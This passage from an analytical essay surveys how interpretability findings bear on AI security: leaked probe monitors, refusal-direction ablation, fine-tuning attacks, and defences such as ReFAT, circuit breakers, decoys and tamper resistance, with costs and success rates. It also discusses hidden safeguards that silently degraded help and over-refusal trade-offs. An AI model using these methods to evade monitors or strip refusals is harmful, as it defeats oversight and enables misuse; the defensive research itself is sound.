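| The training data | A guide to what the monitor treats as harmful | Enough to train an approximate copy |
| The trained probe and its threshold | Almost nothing | The monitor's exact decision on any text |

Probing has been public for too long to keep the idea secret. According to Barez and colleagues, it became popular between 2016 and 2019 as a way to study how networks represent grammar. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes free software that runs probes while a model generates text and can stop an answer before the next token.

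Training data are more sensitive, because they show where the developer drew the line between acceptable and harmful requests and may include attacks that work. Someone without the weights could use the data to train a text classifier that imitates the developer's policy, but it would not necessarily make the same mistakes as the probe. Someone with the weights could train a probe on the data, but it might still differ from the original. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on identical data from different random starting points varied in accuracy. Keeping the data secret offers limited protection, because other people could assemble a rougher collection themselves. Alfano and colleagues generated many of their examples with language models, starting from public catalogues of hacking techniques.

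A trained probe is a list of numbers that is meaningful only for one model's activations. Alfano and colleagues point out that their probe works for a specific model and needs access to its internals. An attacker would learn little from trying the probe on a similar open-weight model, because models that behave alike can arrange their activations differently.

An attacker who has both the probe and the model's weights can compute the monitor's score for any text without the company seeing the attempts. However, most people who have a model's weights don't need to get past its monitor, because they can run the model without one. A leaked probe matters more when the attacker wants something that only the hosted copy can provide. For example, a shop might build its customer assistant on an open-weight model and connect the assistant to its order records. Anyone can download the model, but only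 the shop's copy can read the records. Publishing the trained probe would be a mistake for a company like this, but it would do little harm to a developer that has kept its weights secret, unless someone stole them.

### Secrecy as one layer

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers have since extended this principle to many other systems. If a system is safe only while nobody understands its design, one leak can defeat it, and outsiders can't look for its flaws in the meantime.

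Developers of monitors partly follow this principle. Cunningham and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues describe how they designed, trained and tested their probes, but their papers don't include the trained weights. This openness helped Alfano and colleagues, who adapted their training method from Cunningham and colleagues' work. Anthropic also publishes a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should block or allow, and invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

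The comparison with a cipher has limits, though. A cipher's key is random, so it can't be worked out from the rest of the system, but someone who has the model and the training data can approximate a probe's weights. A good cipher also has no known way to break it without the key, whereas every monitor misses some attacks, even when its details are secret. Keeping the weights secret is still worthwhile because it makes those attacks harder to find, but they work just as well once found.

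Keeping a probe's weights secret barely affects honest users, but hiding the monitor itself can harm them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards that made the model less helpful with building competing AI systems, and it didn't tell users when they took effect. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to hiding it from the people it affected. Someone who gets a poor answer under such a system can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard intervened, so they can't report a false alarm. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Developers can tell users that a monitor exists, what it covers and when it has acted without revealing its weights.

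### Designing for a leak

A developer who expects some details to leak can still limit the damage, most simply by keeping the probe's weights and threshold on the server and returning only the decision. If users could also see the probability, an attacker could tell from each failed attempt whether it had come closer to succeeding.

Using several monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, adding the second monitor stops no more of them. Real monitors fall between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores for jailbreak attempts agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks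 than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

Retraining makes a stolen probe less useful. Developers need to retrain anyway, because a probe can become outdated when the model it monitors changes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this problem as separate from a probe's accuracy. Retraining on the same data could produce nearly the same probe, with the same blind spots, so it helps more when developers add new attacks to the training data. The extra data may help a lot, since Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving after about a million labelled passages.

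Account-level enforcement works because attackers usually fail many times before they succeed. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 evades a monitor, and the company closes an account after ten alarms. An attacker then has about a 1% chance of success per account and would need around 100 accounts on average. A private copy of the monitor is valuable to attackers because they can test prompts offline and avoid most of those alarms. An attacker who can easily open new accounts also avoids much of the penalty.

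The same rule can penalize people whose work resembles an attack. If a probe flagged harmless security questions as often as Google's did, a security professional would reach ten alarms after about 150 questions. A company that counts alarms should therefore count only those that a second monitor confirms, and have a person review the account before closing it. Verifying security professionals in advance would also help. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and similar work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

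## Defences built from the same findings

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a monitor, so its protection has to be in the weights. Several groups have used the research on refusal to build such protection.

### Training without the refusal direction

If a model refuses mainly because one direction is active, a developer can train it to refuse when that direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) present a version of this method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They first examined four very different jailbreaks, including GCG and hand-written templates, and found that all of them moved a model's activations away from the refusal direction. Resetting the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests stopped the jailbreaks from working. Ablating the direction therefore imitates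 many attacks at once and takes far less compute than running them.

ReFAT minimises

L = p·L_ablated + (1 − p)·L_intact + L_helpful

The first two terms measure how poorly the model refuses harmful requests, with the refusal direction removed and with it in place, and p is the share of harmful examples for which it is removed. The third term measures how poorly the model answers harmless requests. The direction moves as the weights change, so the training recomputes it every few steps.

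On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT cut ablation's success rate from 53.3% to 10.4% and GCG's from 27.1% to 13.3%. Training on the same refusals without ablation left ablation's success rate at 50.8%, so the improvement came from the simulated attack. On Gemma 7B, ReFAT cut ablation's success rate from 92.8% to 18.8%. Some GCG prompts still worked, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

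### Circuit breakers

ReFAT strengthens refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead target the internal states in which a model writes harmful content, so that getting past the refusal is no longer enough. Their training runs the original model and the new one on the same harmful text and minimises

max(0, cos(h, h′))

where h is the original activation and h′ the new one. If h is (3, 4), an h′ of (4, −3) is perpendicular to it and brings the loss to zero. A second term keeps activations on harmless text close to the originals. A model that starts to give harmful instructions then ends up in a state from which it can't usefully continue, and it often produces nonsense.

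The average success rate of nine attacks and plain harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss of ability. Writing the start of the model's answer for it worked 84.9% of the time on the original Llama and 3.3% on the defended one. The researchers also trained probes on the same data to stop an answer as soon as one token looked harmful. In a smaller set of tests on Llama, a linear probe let through 9.0% of attacks and circuit breakers let through 3.1%, at about the same rate of false alarms. No attacker in that comparison tried to evade the probe.

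A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with a few simple changes to one of the original attacks. That attack optimises the vectors that represent a prompt's words, without requiring them to match any real words. Zou, Phan and colleagues had measured success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for their own version, and call the attack unrealistically strong. It is unrealistic against a closed model, which accepts only text, but anyone with the weights can use it.

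### Attackers who try again

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested both defences and a new one of their own against more persistent attackers. One attacker removes a direction, computes a new one on the edited model, and repeats this for up to eight rounds. Another uses the automated tool behind the "heretic" tag. The table gives success rates in per cent on Llama 3 8B. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless prompts that look dangerous.

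| Defence | One removal | Repeated removal, worst round | Automated tool | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | not given | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 60 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 75 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 65 | 18.0 | 91.6 |

(The 65% for decoys comes from a version with more varied decoys than the one in the other columns.)

All three defences nearly stop the attack they were designed for, but fail more often than not when an attacker repeats it. ReFAT barely slowed the automated tool. Some of its apparent strength also came from the collapse in the quality of the model's answers after the first removal, because badly written answers are of little use to an attacker. Yu and colleagues had reported that their Llama answered 97.6% of the harmless prompts in a similar test, but Muhamed and colleagues measured only 60.4% on a public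 copy.

The defences also transfer poorly between models. Circuit breakers hardly helped Gemma 2 9B, where ablation succeeded 65.0% of the time with the defence and 66.5% without it. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained six published defences on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They scored harm from 0 to 1 and averaged it over five attacks. Circuit breakers lowered the average from 0.50 to 0.31, but ReFAT raised it to 0.59.

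Muhamed and colleagues got better results with ReFAT than Brugere and colleagues did, though the attacker's success rate ranged from 0% on one model to 57.6% on another. Muhamed's group tried several settings for each model, whereas Brugere's used the published defaults, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Both groups were also promoting a rival defence.

### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and sound alike. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this similarity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They trained three small models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer answers that describe the topic neutrally, refuse, and then explain why. Another 5,711 harmless examples preserved the models' ordinary behaviour. The table shows how abliteration affected the original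 and retrained models.

| Model | Refusals, original (%) | Refusals, retrained (%) | MMLU score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The last column suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities. In two of the three models, abliteration now failed to remove most refusals and lowered exam scores by about five points. The retraining had lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points before any attack.

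Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only the removal of a single direction, and spreading a signal over several directions is a weak defence against an attacker who removes several. The new answers also include some information about the topic before the refusal. In one example, the model explains what email spoofing is and how it supports phishing, then declines to give techniques. That overview is harmless for spoofing, but a developer would have to check that it stays general on more dangerous topics.

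### Repairing one jailbreak

Many models that refuse to explain how to make a petrol bomb will answer if the user asks how people made them in the past. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tried to repair this one weakness. They traced which components contributed when rewording a request in the past tense worked, compared them with cases where the model still refused, and selected the attention heads that appeared only when the rewording worked.

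Switching those heads off in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the jailbreak's success rate only from 42% to 29%. Park and colleagues therefore learned a scaling factor for each channel of each head:

H′ = H ⊙ s

Here H is the head's output, s is the list of factors and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. For example, factors of (1, 0.2) turn an output of (2, 5) into (2, 1). With the scaling in place, they then trained the whole model to refuse past-tense requests, and removed the scaling afterwards. They wanted the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the weak heads.

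| Model | Past-tense jailbreak succeeds (%) | Difficult harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 → 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51 → 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 → 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 → 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 |

The paper describes the method as surgical and says it minimises over-refusal, but the second column contradicts this. Ordinary fine-tuning on past-tense refusals was often worse. In its stronger form, it eliminated the jailbreak in Qwen but made the model refuse 98.5% of the difficult harmless prompts. Knowing which heads to target improved the trade-off but did not come close to removing it. The repair also reduced GCG's success rate against Llama from 15% to 1%.

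### Misleading the attacker's analysis

Abliteration depends on the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, usually a difference of means, and three recent defences try to spoil that estimate.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a defence that replaces the activations that signal refusal with small random vectors and adjusts later parts of the network to read them correctly. It only partly protected Llama 3 8B. Gemma 2 9B kept much more of its tendency to refuse after abliteration than an undefended copy, but the defence alone lowered its score on arithmetic word problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong stresses that a developer has to apply the method before a model's first release, because an attacker can otherwise edit the original weights. This is true of every defence in this section.

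Muhamed and colleagues add a false signal instead. They rewrite a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests trigger a large output perpendicular to the refusal direction. If the real difference between harmful and harmless activations has length 1 and the false signal has length 10, the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the real direction is only 1/√101, or about 0.1. The optimisation takes about two minutes on one GPU and doesn't require retraining the model, so the defence is practical for people who release new versions often. The table of repeated attacks shows that the defence eventually fails if the attacker persists.

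Brugere and colleagues' own defence, INSEP, trains the model to make the two groups overlap along the attacker's direction. It minimises

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average components of harmful and harmless activations along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. Other terms preserve the model's refusals and its useful answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gap between the averages shrank from 2.13 to 0.09 while the typical spread within each group grew from 0.39 to 1.33, so d fell from about 15 to less than 0.01.

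With INSEP, average harm over the eight models was 0.08, compared with 0.50 without a defence. The most damaging attack was removing several directions, which gave a harm score of 0.11. On the small Llama, an attacker who also searched other positions in the prompt raised the worst-case harm to 0.33, and extending the training to those positions lowered it to 0.13. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised new directions on ordinary models, but Brugere and colleagues didn't test that attack on defended models, so INSEP's lead may shrink once other people attack it.

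### Whether hidden refusals make models harder to interpret

Auditors compare average activations too. If a developer trains a model until that comparison finds nothing, or finds a decoy, an outside researcher loses the same information as the attacker. Brugere and colleagues note that Bailey and others have shown that activations can change enough to evade a classifier while the model's behaviour stays the same. More generally, a developer who rewards a model for having unreadable internals might get behaviour that nobody can detect in advance.

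INSEP provides the most direct evidence, because its developers measured what could still be read from the model's activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, the AUC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones along the attacker's direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, no better than guessing. But a slightly better tool, a linear classifier that also accounts for how activations vary within each group, still separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999.

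The training made it harder to explain why the model refuses. When Brugere and colleagues deleted the direction that this better classifier uses, the defended model still refused, with harm of only 0.04, compared with 0.40 after the same deletion on the undefended model. An auditor could still find the information that a request is harmful, but neither of these linear methods found what the refusal depends on, which is why INSEP is useful as a defence.

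Decoys create a different problem, since they give the auditor a wrong answer instead of none. In three models that Muhamed and colleagues examined, the direction an attacker would estimate in the middle of the network was nearly perpendicular to the real one. An auditor who didn't know about the defence could spend weeks studying the decoy. The developer can keep an undefended copy for research, but outsiders would need the developer to provide one.

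Not every defence has this drawback. Circuit breakers sharply change the direction, and often the length, of a model's activations when it enters a harmful state, and Zou, Phan and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect this. After Park and colleagues repaired the Llama model, a probe on one of the targeted heads distinguished past from present tense slightly better than before.

Defences that work by hiding refusal therefore do involve the trade-off, though the evidence so far concerns simple linear tools. It is not yet known whether such training also hides other things an auditor might look for, such as signs of deception. That question should be answered before developers use the training on models they need to audit.

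### Retraining and tamper resistance

None of the defences above stops someone who retrains the model. Brugere and colleagues briefly fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples. Afterwards, harm was between 0.71 and 0.79 for all seven, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. They left this attack out of their main ranking because it didn't separate good defences from bad ones. The fine-tuning result matters more than the ranking for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

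*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, addresses retraining directly. During training, the method repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard survives it. In outline, it minimises

L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the released weights, attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated retraining, and the second term for the model's ordinary abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues applied this both to refusal and to knowledge useful for making weapons. They describe it as the first method to withstand the range of attacks they considered.

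Surviving a chosen set of attacks doesn't show that a safeguard will survive others. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and others, and found that safeguards that had looked durable could fail after small changes to the test, even just a different random seed. Suppose a safeguard survives 80% of retraining runs, depending on the seed. A researcher who tests it once will probably report success, but an attacker who retrains the model ten times with different seeds has an 89% chance of breaking the safeguard at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Qi and colleagues urge developers to claim durability only against attacks they have defined precisely and tested thoroughly.

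Defences against retraining can also fail to stop easier attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that designers of such defences assume an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. Pretrained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to extract it. Well-known attacks that use no fine-tuning raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

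### Removing the capability

Protecting refusal leaves a model's underlying abilities intact, so those abilities determine how much it matters if the protection fails. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for measuring dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed. The paper finds no evidence in public documents that the leading open-weight developers run such tests thoroughly.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. Abliteration does not work against this defence, because the model never learned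 the answers that abliteration would stop it from refusing to give. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents can get around part of the protection.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by suppressing a subject during pretraining. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, the method adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting texts on that subject. Glarou and Jaggi used medical research as a harmless stand-in. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict them as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting papers well is not the same as giving competent instructions, so the result shows how much retraining the model needs more clearly than how safe it is.

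Even a model that has never seen the material may learn it at very different speeds, depending on how its weights are scaled. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) demonstrates this by rescaling weights in ways that leave a model's outputs unchanged. A simple example is a model with two weights, f(x) = abx. Its outputs are the same with a = b = 1 as with a = 8 and b = 1/8, because the product ab is 1 in both cases. But a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 64 in the second, so the second model learns about 32 times as fast.

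In the experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models, rescaling a filtered model's weights one way made it 8.7 percentage points more accurate on dangerous biology questions after an attack. Rescaling an unfiltered model's weights another way made it 17.3 points less accurate, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous material. A model can therefore pass a retraining test because its weights are hard to train, and an attacker who knows this can rescale them before retraining.

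Filtering is harder for hacking because the same skills are useful for ordinary programming. A developer who filters out material on cyberattacks may still produce a model that hacks better than its predecessor, if general progress in programming adds more ability than the filter removes. Anyone who removes that model's refusals can then use its remaining hacking ability.

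## How much interpretability added to what attackers could already do

Many people who remove a model's refusals could have done so without interpretability research. Judging a published finding fairly therefore means considering its marginal uplift, which is what it adds to what attackers could already do.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases from the earlier sections. The "maker" is whoever trained or runs the model under attack.

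| Tool | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Cost | Can the maker fix it? | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps of an image classifier | Weights | A chosen wrong answer from few changed pixels | Under a second per image | Partly, by keeping the weights secret | Gradient attacks that change every pixel a little |
| Gradients returned as explanations | Queries | A copy of the model | One query for a linear model, about 10 to 100 for small image networks | Yes, by not returning them | Copying from predictions, with many more queries |
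| Explanations of single decisions | Queries and a person's record | Signs that the record was in the training data | Training a few similar models | Partly, by blurring the explanations | Measuring the model's error on the record |
| Attributions of malware features | A way to add files to the training data | Malware that the classifier lets through | About 1% to 4% of the training files | Partly, by filtering the data | Backdoor triggers chosen in other ways |
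| Refusal direction | Weights | A model that seldom refuses | Under $5 for 70 billion parameters, about $4,400 for GLM-5.3 | Only before release, and so far incompletely | Fine-tuning |
| Steering vectors | Control of the activations | Compliance while the vector is in use | One vector for all prompts | A host can filter the answers, but not on a downloaded copy | Fine-tuning or jailbreak prompts |
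| Sparse autoencoder features | Weights and a trained autoencoder | Compliance on some prompts | A search for each prompt | As for steering | Abliteration, which is simpler |
| Prompt search guided by gradients or activations | Weights of an open model, then text access to the target | A jailbreak prompt that may transfer | Seconds to hours per prompt | Partly, with monitors and more training | Handwritten jailbreaks |
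| A leaked probe | The probe and the monitored model's weights | Private practice against the monitor | One run of the model per attempt | Mostly, by retraining the probe | Trial and error on the live service |

Attackers have an alternative to every tool in the table. Interpretability mostly let them carry out known kinds of attack with fewer queries, fewer changed pixels, less computing time or less training data. The benefit ranges from saving hundreds of queries, for someone copying a linear image classifier, to no detectable gain, for someone who can already compute a model's error on a person's record.

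The cases also differ in how long the attacker's advantage lasts. A company that runs its own model can withdraw an explanation feature or retrain a monitor, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. A technique that saves a little effort in attacking open-weight models can therefore matter for longer than one that saves a lot of effort in attacking a hosted service. This makes refusal removal the most important case to examine, and researchers have also studied its main alternative, fine-tuning, in detail.

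### The 2024 authors' own assessment

Arditi and colleagues argued that people already knew how to remove safeguards from open weights by fine-tuning. Their method was simpler, because it needed less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and no examples of harmful answers. They conceded that it "marginally lowers the bar" for attackers, but judged that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights.

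When they first described the method online, they gave a second reason, which was that the developers of all the chat models in the study had also released base versions that had never had safety training. This reason is fairly weak, because a base model is a poor substitute for a chat model that no longer refuses. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on how harmful their answers to dangerous requests were. The chat version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before any attack and the base version only 0.31, probably because the base version is bad at following instructions.

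### What fine-tuning cost

The argument about fine-tuning is much better. Half a year before anyone had heard of abliteration, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the refusals of the most capable open-weight model of the time. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

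h = Wx + BAx

Here x is the input to the matrix and h is the output. Training changes only B and A. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers, but a B with four columns and an A with four rows contain only 8,000 between them.

The project needed one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of generating harmful training examples. On a test of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned one refused 5. The model's score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, went from 62% to 63% after fine-tuning.

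Fine-tuning soon became much cheaper. In July 2024, a few weeks after the paper by Arditi and colleagues, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported that standard fine-tuning removed the safeguards of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took half an hour on a free online service. These figures exclude the cost of the training data, two private collections of about 5,000 and 18,000 questions with answers. Ablation therefore had no real advantage in computing cost, but it spared the attacker from collecting such data.

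The two methods are also mathematically close. Abliteration replaces W with W − r(rᵀW), where r is the refusal direction. This is the same as adding BA to W, with B = −r and A = rᵀW, so B has a single column and A a single row. Abliteration is therefore a very small LoRA edit, and interpretability contributed a way to calculate it from average activations instead of learning it from examples.

Even the saving in data is smaller than it seems, because an attacker without any harmful answers to train on already had another option. Researchers had reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

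### Comparing the results

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published in July 2025, also compares ablation with fine-tuning as ways to remove refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The fine-tuning used either 51 harmful examples or up to 1,000 safe ones. In the table, the first number is the percentage of requests about biological weapons that each model complied with. The number in brackets is the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions, scored out of 100 by another language model.

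| Model | Original | Ablated | 51 harmful examples | 1,000 safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 (80) | 67 (81) | 58 (58) | 26 (73) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 (93) | 98 (92) | 73 (70) | 86 (81) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 (97) | 99 (98) | 78 (84) | 66 (90) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 (97) | not available | 80 (92) | 77 (89) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 (93) | 99 (93) | 98 (88) | 91 (77) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 (97) | 98 (97) | 92 (89) | 94 (84) |

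In all nine models given both treatments, ablation produced more compliance and better trivia answers than fine-tuning on harmful examples. It was less reliable on very small and very large models. The researchers found no usable direction in the smallest Qwen, which has half a billion parameters, and failed to make a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

The toolkit estimates dangerous capability by multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 0.00 × 0.73 = 0 for the original, 0.98 × 0.74 = 0.73 after ablation, and 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The "safety gap" is the difference between the original model's score and the modified model's score. Neither method changes accuracy much, so almost the whole gap comes from higher compliance. The gap grows with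 model size because larger models answer more of the science questions correctly.

The estimate is rough. Each question has four options, so a model that never refused and picked answers at random would still score about 0.25. Choosing the right option is also much easier than giving instructions that someone could follow.

The comparison probably understates what fine-tuning can do. Fifty-one examples is very few, and the sample answers in the paper agree to help but then ask the user for more details. A model that picks up this habit would look less compliant and do worse at trivia. Volkov, who had thousands of examples, found little loss of ability with either fine-tuning or ablation. However, he measured ability with multiple-choice tests, and the toolkit's results show that answers can get worse while scores on such tests stay the same.

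Hossain and colleagues gave fine-tuning a better chance by trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only results where the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a difficult exam. At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, with harmfulness scores above 0.74. In a smaller follow-up, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after training on 64 examples, so a small dataset can be enough for someone who tunes the process carefully. When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on the exam, down from 59%. Their nine attacks did not include refusal ablation, so the study can't show whether it works better than fine-tuning when an expert uses it.

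These results support Arditi and colleagues' claim that their method gave attackers no new ability. They also suggest that an inexperienced person is more likely to get a good model by using ablation.

### Where fine-tuning is blocked

Ablation adds more when a developer has protected a model against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues attacked a Llama 3.1 8B model protected by SEAM, a defence that makes training on harmful examples damage the model's ordinary abilities. SEAM pushes the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks in opposite directions, so a training step that improves one makes the other worse. Ablation doesn't trigger this damage because it involves no such training.

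On HarmBench, ablation raised the attack success rate from 1% to 93%, while writing the start of the model's answer for it reached only 10%. The scoring behind the 93% favors the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. The rate was also 93% with ten versions. The best single version, which the researchers chose using other prompts, succeeded on 8% of the HarmBench requests, but on 58% and 84% in two other tests.

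This is the clearest case of refusal research giving attackers something the usual alternative did not. This advantage has mattered little in practice so far, because developers have rarely used such defences on popular models and attackers have broken some of them by fine-tuning slightly differently.

Developers might reduce the uplift by making refusal harder to ablate. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. After attacks that remove one or more directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above it. Only the increase in OLMo was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Each attack had a fixed search budget, so an attacker who searched longer might do better.

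Young also tested a newer method, now the default in the automated tool behind the "heretic" tag. It adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs similar to those for harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction. The results were just as mixed, ranging from 26 points less refusal in the newer model to 34 points more. Conceptually, this method falls between ablation and fine-tuning. As people adopt it, the models they produce depend less directly on the 2024 discovery.

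### Ease of use

A method can increase risk without making anything new possible if it lets many more people do something that used to take skill. Researchers argued about this in an online discussion of the original work. One sceptic doubted that anyone who compared all the options fairly would choose ablation over carefully tuned fine-tuning. Someone replied that fine-tuning can be troublesome and expensive. A co-author thought ablation might suit people with little computer memory, since training needs much more, but admitted they hadn't compared the methods properly.

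After thousands of abliterated models appeared, the author wrote that they still didn't know why people preferred the method. They took its popularity as evidence that it beat fine-tuning on some measure. In a later comment, they recalled thinking that publishing was clearly fine, because anyone who cared enough would fine-tune a model, and one such person could supply everyone else. They now considered this partly wrong, because there was real demand for an easier method. They guessed that low cost and other people's tutorials and software explained that demand, but still believed that open models without refusals would have been available whether or not they had published.

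Some evidence suggests that ease matters. Volkov notes that 20 days passed before someone published a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without refusals, and that version was abliterated. Anyone with a suitable dataset could have fine-tuned the model in under an hour. This is only one model, but it suggests that few people had both the data and the wish to share the result.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers a longer period, reports that the number of new modified models rose from about 89 to 338 a month after a tool reduced the process to a single command in November 2025. Just under half of the tool's users had published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. The difference is more striking because the tool's users had had less time to publish a second.

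But the tool came out about a year and a half after the method, so much of the increase is due to good software. Somebody could have written an equally convenient program for fine-tuning. More models also don't necessarily mean more use. According to 10a Labs, the number of new applications built on uncensored models began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the tool existed. The growth coincided with improvements in software for running ready-made models at home. For most users, being able to run a modified model easily evidently matters more than how easy it was to make.

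### Why download counts can't settle the question

Suppose n people use an abliterated model, and a share q of them would otherwise have found an equally useful model made in another way. The number of additional users is

n(1 − q)

With 10,000 users, this is 500 if q is 0.95 and 5,000 if q is 0.5. Download counts give a rough idea of n but no information about q.

Comparing downloads before and after the paper would not solve this problem, and the data are poor anyway. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) notes that Hugging Face gives only each model's total downloads, without a history. 10a Labs' records of uploads begin in January 2024, only a few months before the method became public. Meta also released Llama 3 in the same month that the method was first described, so interest in modified models might have risen even without the method.

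The number of modified models is also a poor measure of use. On Hugging Face, 249 of about 714,000 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Thousands of abliterated models may therefore have very few users in total, and a single popular one may have more than all the others combined.

It is also unclear what would have happened if Arditi and colleagues had kept their method secret. Wang and Shu had already used steering vectors to weaken refusal in 2023. In the online discussion, members of another research group said their own public code had shown how to bypass refusal by subtracting a direction. Arditi and colleagues replied that the code covered one prompt on one model, and that they had not been able to make simple subtraction work consistently. Either way, several groups were close to the same result. Secrecy would probably have delayed abliteration by some months, so publishing the method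 mostly helped attackers by making it available that much sooner.

### Who gained

Interpretability added almost nothing for an organised group with a programmer who can train models, unless the model had a defence against fine-tuning. At most, the group might have got slightly better answers from an abliterated model.

Hobbyists gained the most. Many had no dataset and little experience training models, and the method let them modify new models quickly and repeatedly. People who only download models gained indirectly, because they had more models to choose from and waited less for them, but they would probably have had some unrestricted models anyway. Arditi and colleagues were therefore right about capable attackers but underestimated how much the method would interest everyone else.

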